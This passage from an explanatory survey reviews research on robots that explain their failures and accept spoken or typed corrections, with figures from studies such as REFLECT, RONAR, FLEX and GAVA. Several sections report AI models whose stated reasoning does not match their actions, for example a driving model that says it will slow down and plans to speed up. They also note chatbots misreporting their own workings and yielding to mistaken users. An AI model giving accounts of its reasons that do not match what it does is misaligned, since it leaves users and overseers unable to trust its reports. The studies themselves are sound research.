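4. **Explanation.** GPT-4 writes one or two sentences about what went wrong.
5. **Correction plan.** GPT-4 uses the explanation to write new steps, and the program matches each one to an action the robot can perform.

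In one case, the robot had to boil water. It filled a pot, put it on the fourth burner and turned on the second. Every step passed the check, because the plan only called for putting the pot on "stove burner" and turning on "stove burner". GPT-4 therefore received the plan and the final scene, in which the pot stood on a cold burner. It explained that the pot was not on the active burner, and traced the failure to 49 seconds in, when the robot turned on the burner. Its correction plan turned off the second burner and turned on the fourth. Someone asked to approve the original plan would probably have accepted it, since it didn't say which burner to use.

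44 seconds into another run, the robot tried to put the pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The record for second 36 included the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 could explain that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

The researchers tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 with a real robot arm. They separated failures in carrying out an action from failures in the plan.

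| Result in 2023 | Simulation, action failed | Simulation, plan was wrong | Real arm, action failed | Real arm, plan was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation correct | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Time of failure found | 96.0% | 80.7% | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Correction plan worked | 79.1% | 80.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Correction plan worked without an explanation | 41.9% | 56.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

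The check on the explanations was fairly strong, because groups of three people compared GPT-4's account of each failure with the known cause. The simulation figures are too favourable in one respect, because the program received perfect information about which objects were present. In the tests on a real robot arm, a person steered the arm to imitate failures. Leaving out sound in these tests lowered the share of correct explanations for failed actions from 68.8% to 50.0%.

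GPT-4 was explaining a record of events. It had not chosen the robot's movements, so it didn't need to know its own workings, which chatbots often misreport. But it could use only what the record contained. Liu and colleagues note that REFLECT is weaker on faults in fine motor control, which a list of objects and positions barely captures. They didn't test whether the explanations helped a non-expert repair anything.

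*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a newer assistive robot that explains its failures using data from its own software modules, such as the one that locates objects. The robot's explanations were correct for all failures to locate an object and for 79% of errors in its record of the situation. Its suggestions for recovery were right 78% of the time. A model that had only the camera images did considerably worse. The planned user study has not yet been done.

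### RONAR: a running account of what the robot does

REFLECT analyses a task after it has failed, whereas RONAR describes the task as it happens. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built RONAR for Stretch, a one-armed household robot. At selected moments, RONAR summarises what the robot sees, what its parts are doing and where it is in its plan. A language model turns these summaries into a narration that avoids repeating earlier information. Users can choose alerts only, a plain account in a few sentences, or a technical one with all the numbers.

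To test whether the narration helps people understand failures, the researchers recruited 24 people with varied experience of robots. Most were young, and nearly half had a master's degree. Each watched four failures from a task in which the robot had to put a cup in the sink, and saw each failure in a different display:

- the robot's video
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
- the video with selected images and the robot's current step
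- the same display with RONAR's narration

Participants wrote down when the failure happened and then, once they knew the correct time, why it happened. Three robotics experts judged the explanations. With the narration, people were most accurate, and they found and explained failures faster than with plain video. The sensor graphs didn't make them more accurate than the video alone, so the extra data helped only when it was put into words.

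Wang and colleagues also write that RONAR helps people recover from failures more efficiently. But participants only had to locate and explain recorded failures, not get a robot working again. The experiment by Das and colleagues suggests that explanations help least when people move from naming a fault to fixing it.

The narration can also miss the failure. At the setting the researchers used, RONAR kept about 30 of every 1,018 frames, and in only 62% of cases did they include one within 1.5 seconds of the failure. Other frames may still show the result, such as an empty gripper, but RONAR has to infer what happened. When experts compared its explanations with the true causes, RONAR scored about 11% better than REFLECT, though REFLECT had to work without sound because Stretch has no microphone.

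### Asking a bystander for help

Even when a robot can identify what help it needs, an accurate and clear request can fail if the listener doesn't know the words. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using a browser game and no physical robot. Some participants played the robot and wrote requests for help, for example saying which two parts to connect. Others read a request and tried to carry it out, without being able to ask questions.

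The paper labels these readers "experts" or "novices" according to what they saw on the screen. "Experts" saw the names of the parts and rooms or a guide to the controls, while "novices" did not. Of the participants who gave a field of work or study, 65% named computing, engineering or robotics, so most of them were not laypeople.

For 321 requests that both kinds of reader received, readers with the extra information succeeded 76.9% of the time and those without it 60.1%. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each reader's overall success rate. The difference was largest in the repair task, where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak". Readers without labels did better when the request also described a part's colour or shape.

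Three current language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, then wrote 24 requests for 70 readers. The gap was almost the same, with success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%. The models had not been told which kind of reader would get each request, so they might do better with that information. A robot can safely default to both naming and describing the part, since an expert loses little by reading that the part is blue.

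Robots can also ask for help without words. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) describes a robot arm without a voice that moves suddenly to show that it can't grasp an object. People can tell from such a gesture that the robot is stuck, but they may not know how to help.

### Robots that announce their next action

A robot that announces its next action gives people a chance to stop it before it makes a mistake. Hunt and colleagues describe a system that generates a picture of the finished scene before the robot starts, so the user can spot a misunderstanding. Wulff and colleagues trained one model to produce both a short sentence about the next action and the codes for the movement. The training data came from a robot arm that pushes coloured shapes across a board.

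The researchers tested the model on recorded examples, not with people. They compared each sentence it produced with a human description of the same action, mainly by counting shared words, which is a crude test. In one example, the direction was towards the centre in the model's sentence but diagonal to the green star in the human description, and nobody can tell without the picture whether these are the same place.

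The model often predicted movements better when it also wrote a sentence, but it was still poor at the task. Even in the best configuration, the similarity between the predicted and recorded directions was only 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The researchers did not measure whether the sentence matched the movement, and they warn that nothing guarantees it. The movements were slightly more accurate when the model produced them before the sentence. In that order, though, the sentence can't have influenced the movement and can at best report it accurately.

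### When the words and the movement disagree

Reasoning models write a plan before the robot moves, so the plan could guide the movement, but it doesn't always. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot had to put soup and butter in a basket. The model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. A user could see from the plan that the robot had picked up the wrong object, but not why.

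The researchers reduced such mismatches by having the model propose several movements for each step. They simulated the result of each, and a second model chose the one that best fitted the written plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. The method makes the plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, but in a real kitchen it would need an accurate simulation of the room.

Self-driving software can also give reasons that don't match its plans. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe a model that wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up. They ran five consistency checks, including whether the description fitted the scene and whether the planned path fitted the stated reason. A model trained only on examples of driving passed all five in 27.7% of scenes. Extra training that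 rewarded consistency raised this to 61.4%, although the planned path was about 4% less accurate than that of the best version trained for accuracy alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made these judgements. It agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the extra training, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly. On 66 scenes with an added hazard, such as a fire on the road, the retrained model gave a fitting reason and a matching path in only about five (7.6%), and a leading driving model did so in about three.

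Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary but not enough, since a reason can fit the path without having caused it. As with text, a stronger test is to change the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts a robot's reasoning short and measures how much its movement changes. When the researchers removed the reasoning entirely, the movement changed little, probably because the underlying model had first learned to act without reasoning.

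Two studies of another model, DeepThinkVLA, changed the content of the reasoning instead. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), removing the reasoning changed the actions in 18.6% of comparisons, and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2%. The reasoning had some influence, but the changes were hard to predict, and correcting false statements in it did not detectably improve task success. The words mattered more in one case from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026). When the researchers replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" in the reasoning but left the instruction unchanged, the robot lifted the cream cheese box.

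These results may be consistent if the model relies more on the object names in its reasoning than on the other statements there. In that case, a sentence about what the robot will pick up would be more useful to Maria than one about why.

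## Correcting a robot in words

Suppose Maria's robot closes its gripper two centimetres short of the milk carton, and she tells it, "A bit further." Depending on its software, the robot may use her correction in one of five ways.

| What changes | What Maria might say | How long the change usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Move the cereal box out of the way first" | As long as the software keeps the plan |
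| The instruction | "Put the milk on the counter" instead of "Pop the milk on the side" | That attempt |
| The features the robot takes into account | "Keep the milk away from my laptop" | Until another correction changes them |
| The movement | "Reach a bit further" | That moment, or every attempt if the software stores the adjustment |
| The trained model | Any of these, saved as training data | Until the next round of training |

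### Changing the plan

As with an agent, the user can correct a robot's written plan before the robot moves. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for a two-armed robot that does kitchen tasks. GPT-5.1 turns a typed request into steps such as "pick and place", and each step contains smaller ones, such as closing the gripper. Users can type a new request, reorder the steps or change a number, such as where a cup should go. They then watch the result in a simulation.

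Thirty-five people with little experience of robots used three versions of the program for a task such as setting a table. One version hid the plan, one showed the main steps, and the full version showed every detail and allowed edits. People felt more in control with the full version than with the plan hidden (3.50 against 3.15) and found the robot easier to understand (4.77 against 4.34). But they did not complete significantly more of the task, and all three versions scored below average for usability. The full version also took more effort than the one showing only the main steps.

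Editing helped most when a correction was hard to put into words. One participant found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it. Others struggled because similar requests produced different plans. Sometimes a new order of steps had left the arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its target. The participants didn't know this, and one remained confused about why the same request had worked once and then failed twice. A user who doesn't know the cause may keep rewording the request, even though the wording didn't cause the failure.

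*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a robot that gets its first plan from a video of a person doing the task. The software describes positions in short phrases, for example that the cup touches the centre of the plate. The user then speaks corrections, and a language model edits the plan. The model can also add changes the user didn't ask for, such as making the robot carry a cup more slowly when the user mentions that it is full. If an edit makes the plan worse, the user can restore the previous version. A researcher gave the corrections in the first test, and people with varying experience of robot programming gave them in a second.

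### Changing the instruction

A plain vision-language-action model has no written plan to edit, so the user can only reword the request. Changing one word can determine whether the robot succeeds. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) measured this effect in simulation with two such models, π0 and π0.5.

| Model | Better wording | Success | Worse wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
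| π0.5 | "Switch on the stove" | 100% | "Switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "Fire up the stove" | 100% | "Turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "Purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same without "purple" | 8% |

A user could hardly guess these patterns. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. Calling the eggplant "purple" raised it by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. The researchers searched for extreme cases like these, and they compared hundreds of pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the smaller differences are therefore probably due to chance, but chance can't explain a difference between 100% and 2% over 50 attempts each.

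The researchers also collected ordinary wordings from 37 acquaintances aged 11 to 85, whose familiarity with AI ranged from none to professional. The participants watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with their 363 different wordings and in 36.1% with the standard instructions. The participants were writing first requests rather than corrections, but the same model processes a reworded request.

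To reduce the problem, Watts and Cui had a language model derive 10 to 20 rules from thousands of scored wordings, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". Another model then rewrites each request to follow these rules before the robot moves. With the acquaintances' wordings, this raised the success rate from 23% to about 28%, still well below the rate with the standard instructions.

If Maria's robot fails when she asks it to "pop the milk on the side", that is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Non-experts who test chatbots often give up on an idea after one failure, and that habit would mislead them here.

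Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a model to reword a robot's instruction repeatedly while the robot works. The training software tries 16 variants of an instruction sequence on the robot, and the model learns from those that raise success most. In one test, a person took a green cube back out of the blue bin. With its original instruction, the robot then put the cube in the wrong bin. The trained model detected the change and told the robot to put the cube in the blue bin, which it did. AI models produced all the rewordings, so the study does not show how well users could come up with them.

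New wording can also make the robot do worse. A second component therefore predicts from the first camera images how much rewording will help, and the robot keeps the original instruction unless the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the predicted benefit would exceed it in only 10% of the cases where rewording had done harm. The table compares this calibrated threshold with rewording whenever the predicted benefit is not negative.

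| Share of cases in which the system reworded | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording would do harm, simulation | 38.9% | 9.3% |
| Rewording would do harm, real robot | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Rewording would help, simulation | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Rewording would help, real robot | 100% | 99.6% |

The overall success rate in simulation was 70.9% when the system always reworded, 75.0% with the simple threshold and 76.0% with the calibrated one. Most of the gain came from letting the system skip rewording. The limit on harmful rewording holds only in situations like those used for calibration. A similar predictor might help Maria decide when to stop trying synonyms, but the researchers did not test that use.

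### Changing what the robot takes into account

New wording affects one attempt, but people also have preferences they want a robot to remember, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which represents such preferences with features. A feature is a measurable property of the scene, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. The robot scores each possible path with a weighted sum and takes the path with the highest score:

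score = *θ*<sub>1</sub> × feature 1 + *θ*<sub>2</sub> × feature 2 + …

Suppose the direct path is 60 cm long and passes 10 cm from the laptop, while a detour is 80 cm long and stays 40 cm away. If the robot considers only length, with a weight of −1, the direct path scores higher (−60 against −80). If it also considers the distance to the laptop, with a weight of 2, the detour scores higher (0 against −40).

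In FLEX, the user's words determine which features count, and demonstrations of good paths determine their weights. After each correction, a language model can add a missing feature, generalise a narrow one, or mask one that doesn't matter. The paper's example follows a robot carrying coffee through five changes to the table, with a user who wants to protect all electronic devices but never says so.

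| On the table | Correction | Operation | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add | Bowl |
| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add | Bowl, laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask | Laptop |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None | Laptop |
| Phone only | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise | Electronic devices |

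The first correction is a mistake, because the user doesn't care about the bowl. It does no harm until the bowl and the laptop are in the same place, when one feature pulls the robot closer and the other pushes it away. In the fourth row, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is next to it. The path looks good, so the user has no reason to object until the laptop is gone and the robot stops avoiding the phone. A list of the robot's current features, like the word bars in EluciDebug, might have revealed the problem earlier.

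The researchers first tested FLEX on seven simulated navigation problems with corrections they had written themselves. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while an earlier method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In separate tests, adding went wrong in 8.6% of cases, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

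Twelve people recruited through a university, including five novices in robotics, then typed corrections in their own words. The researchers had fixed the preference in advance, and participants watched the robot's current path and the desired one in a simulation before typing. Compared with the method that only adds features, they rated FLEX significantly better at doing the task, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour alone. Compared with a method that only masks features, starting from a long list of them, they rated it significantly better at understanding what they wanted. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

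The researchers tested these naturally worded corrections on a real robot arm, combining them with demonstrations recorded by experts. FLEX had learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. The participants' words were therefore good enough to choose the features, but experts still supplied the movements used to set the weights.

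FLEX uses words only to choose features, so it cannot use a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", which requires giving a feature a larger weight. The language model also relies on common sense, so it may misinterpret a preference that few people share.

### Changing the movement

Sometimes a robot has the right goal but misses by a few centimetres. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a single sentence can fix without changing the robot's model. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside the models' fine-tuning data. One annotator sorted the failures into four classes.

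| Class of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Within reach of their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% | No |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% | No |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches for the right object but not low enough | 23% | 22% | Yes |
| Multi-step planning | Does the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% | No |

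Their method repairs only execution misalignment because it turns the sentence into a short push on the arm. A person watches a video of the failure and writes, for example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." GPT-5 mini translates this into a direction, a size and a time window. The software then adds the push *δ* to the model's own action *a* during that window:

*a*<sub>corrected</sub> = *a* + *δ*

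Outside the window, the model acts alone. A push can lower the gripper, but it can't specify which bowl the person meant. This limit comes from using words as a push, since a new plan or instruction, also given in words, can name a different bowl.

In simulation, the researchers replayed the push on failed attempts. This repaired 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones, where most failures belonged to the other classes. Some of the repaired attempts might have succeeded on a second try without the push, but the researchers did not compare the push with plain retries.

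The real-robot results are more convincing because the software applied the push on every attempt in those tests. The researchers moved the base of a robot arm, which made the arm miss its grasps.

| Task after the move | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
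| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A stored push can also spoil attempts that would have gone well. The change in the success rate is

*p* × *ρ* − (1 − *p*) × *β*

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail without the push, *ρ* the share of those that it repairs, and *β* the share of successful attempts that it breaks. In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, the push repaired 5 of 9 failures and broke 8 of 41 successes. This gives 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, or three fewer successes in 50 attempts. The method works best when the robot makes the same mistake every time, as it did after its base had moved.

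The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, taking 40 to 80 seconds each on the real robot. They knew the robot well, whereas Maria would have to recognise the class of failure and judge when and how far to push. When GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and wrote corrections, it repaired none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the person's sense of size and timing explains the difference, although they tried only one model with a simple prompt.

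They also cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. It interpreted the tasks well but made errors in lift height, approach angle and timing. If newer models misinterpret fewer requests, more of what people need to say may be small corrections to the movement.

### From spoken correction to training data

None of the pushes teaches the model anything, so a new task or a new camera position needs a new sentence. An earlier system did learn from what people said. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used two trained models. A high-level model looks at the scene and issues a short instruction about every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level model turns the instruction into movements. Spoken corrections work in two stages:

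1. The person says "stop" and then, for example, "move a bit to the left". This sentence temporarily replaces the high-level model's instruction, and the low-level model carries it out.
2. The software saves the sentence with the camera images from around that moment. The researchers later train the high-level model on these examples, and it begins to issue such corrections itself.

They tested this using a two-armed robot on three tasks, each with several stages. The table shows how much success at the various stages improved over the original robot's.

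| Task | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a bag | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Preparing a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a 15-point difference is only three trials. Still, on two of the three tasks the trained robot kept most of the benefit without anyone watching. Before fine-tuning it rarely corrected itself, but afterwards it would, for example, open its gripper wider before trying to grasp an object again.

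The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. But such operators had also recorded the robot's training examples, steering it by remote control while describing their actions aloud. Unlike a new owner, they probably had a good idea of which phrases the robot would recognise. The low-level model also stayed the same throughout, so a correction could only use movements it had already learned. Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect.

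### Carrying a correction over to new situations

Training on corrections often teaches the robot what to do in one arrangement of objects and little about why. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to extract the reason. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes control of the arm, puts the situation right and describes the problem, for example that the mug must stay upright when the robot puts it on a plate. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then writes a small program that calculates a cost:

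cost = gate × (correction + *λ* × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies, here while the robot is putting the mug down, and 0 otherwise. The correction term grows as the mug tilts. The task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and *λ* sets the weight of this term.

The software tests each program against the recording, checking that the cost is higher just before the person took over than while the person was in control. If it isn't, the vision-language model revises the program. Later, when the cost passes a threshold, the robot's model, which is unchanged, proposes several movements. The software predicts the result of each, and the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

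On a simulated task with a coffee mug, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, with the objects in new positions. When the model was instead retrained on recorded takeovers, it succeeded only 28% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about how many corrections the retraining used, giving the same number in one place and three times as many in another. On a real robot, three to six corrections per task raised average progress from 35.1% to 61.0%. The advantage over the uncorrected model was statistically clear in the original arrangement and in new scenes, but not when the objects had only moved within the same scene.

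In another test, the robot learned from a single correction to avoid the steam handle of a coffee machine. When the researchers then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes, it detected the danger and avoided the handle every time. Every trial contained the danger, so the test does not show how often the robot would interfere when there was no danger.

Bahety and colleagues don't say who made the corrections, and they report no user study. The user also has to steer the arm, which takes more effort than giving a correction in words. The method works for faults that depend on how things are positioned, such as a tilted mug or a collision, but it does not directly represent force, which matters when the robot squeezes the milk carton too hard.

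Much of this evidence comes from one model, π0.5, which was used in this study and in those by Watts and Cui, Jeong and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues. Robots that run other models may respond to words differently.

### When the person is wrong

A robot that remembers corrections will also remember mistaken ones. Chatbots often give way to a mistaken user, but a robot can go and look. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, present GAVA, a program that treats a correction as a claim which may be true or false. It can accept the claim, reject it, check it or ask the person, and it picks the response with the lowest expected cost. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the first two responses cost

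accept: (1 − *p*) × cost of believing a false claim

reject: *p* × cost of dismissing a true claim

In one example, a robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has seen no evidence for or against this, so *p* is 50%. Both kinds of mistake have a penalty of 1.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | 0.50 |
| Reject | 0.50 |
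| Ask the person, assuming a correct reply | 0.25 |
| Go to the cabinet and look | 0.10 |

The robot goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, so it can't yet judge the claim. It opens the door, sees a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the claim.

The main test used a text-only household simulation. At each of 162 points in various tasks, the researchers generated a true claim about where an object was and a matching false one, each in three wordings, for a total of 972 corrections. Half the corrections were false, so a robot that accepted all of them was right half the time, as was one that rejected all of them. GAVA was right every time, but so was a simple rule that always checks. In this simulation, looking into a cabinet gives a complete and correct list of its contents, which a real camera would not provide.

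Deciding when a robot can safely skip the check is harder. In a second version, GAVA estimates *p* from where objects usually were in its training data. If a wrong decision carries a penalty of 6 and a look carries a penalty of 1, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the robot decides without looking and will sometimes believe a false claim or dismiss a true one. It made 4 such errors in total in 340 scenarios in one set of tasks, and 4 in 308 in another. When it had to decide from the estimate without being able to look or ask, it made 32 errors in the second set.

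This version saved about half an action per scenario compared with the one that assumed 50%. It did not reliably beat a program that had the same estimates and could ask the person but not look. The errors had no lasting effect, because the robot kept searching and finished every task. A wrong belief would matter more if the robot acted on it in a way it couldn't undo, such as throwing something away.

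All the speakers were simulated, and the false claims did not have to resemble mistakes that people make. Real mistakes are often plausible. If Maria says the milk is in the fridge when she has left it on the table, a robot that relies on where milk is usually kept may accept this without checking.

GAVA's test covered only claims about where things are. The robot can check "The milk is in the fridge" by opening the door, but "Keep away from my laptop" expresses a wish, which no observation could show to be false. A robot in Maria's kitchen would need to distinguish claims from wishes before deciding whether to check what she says.
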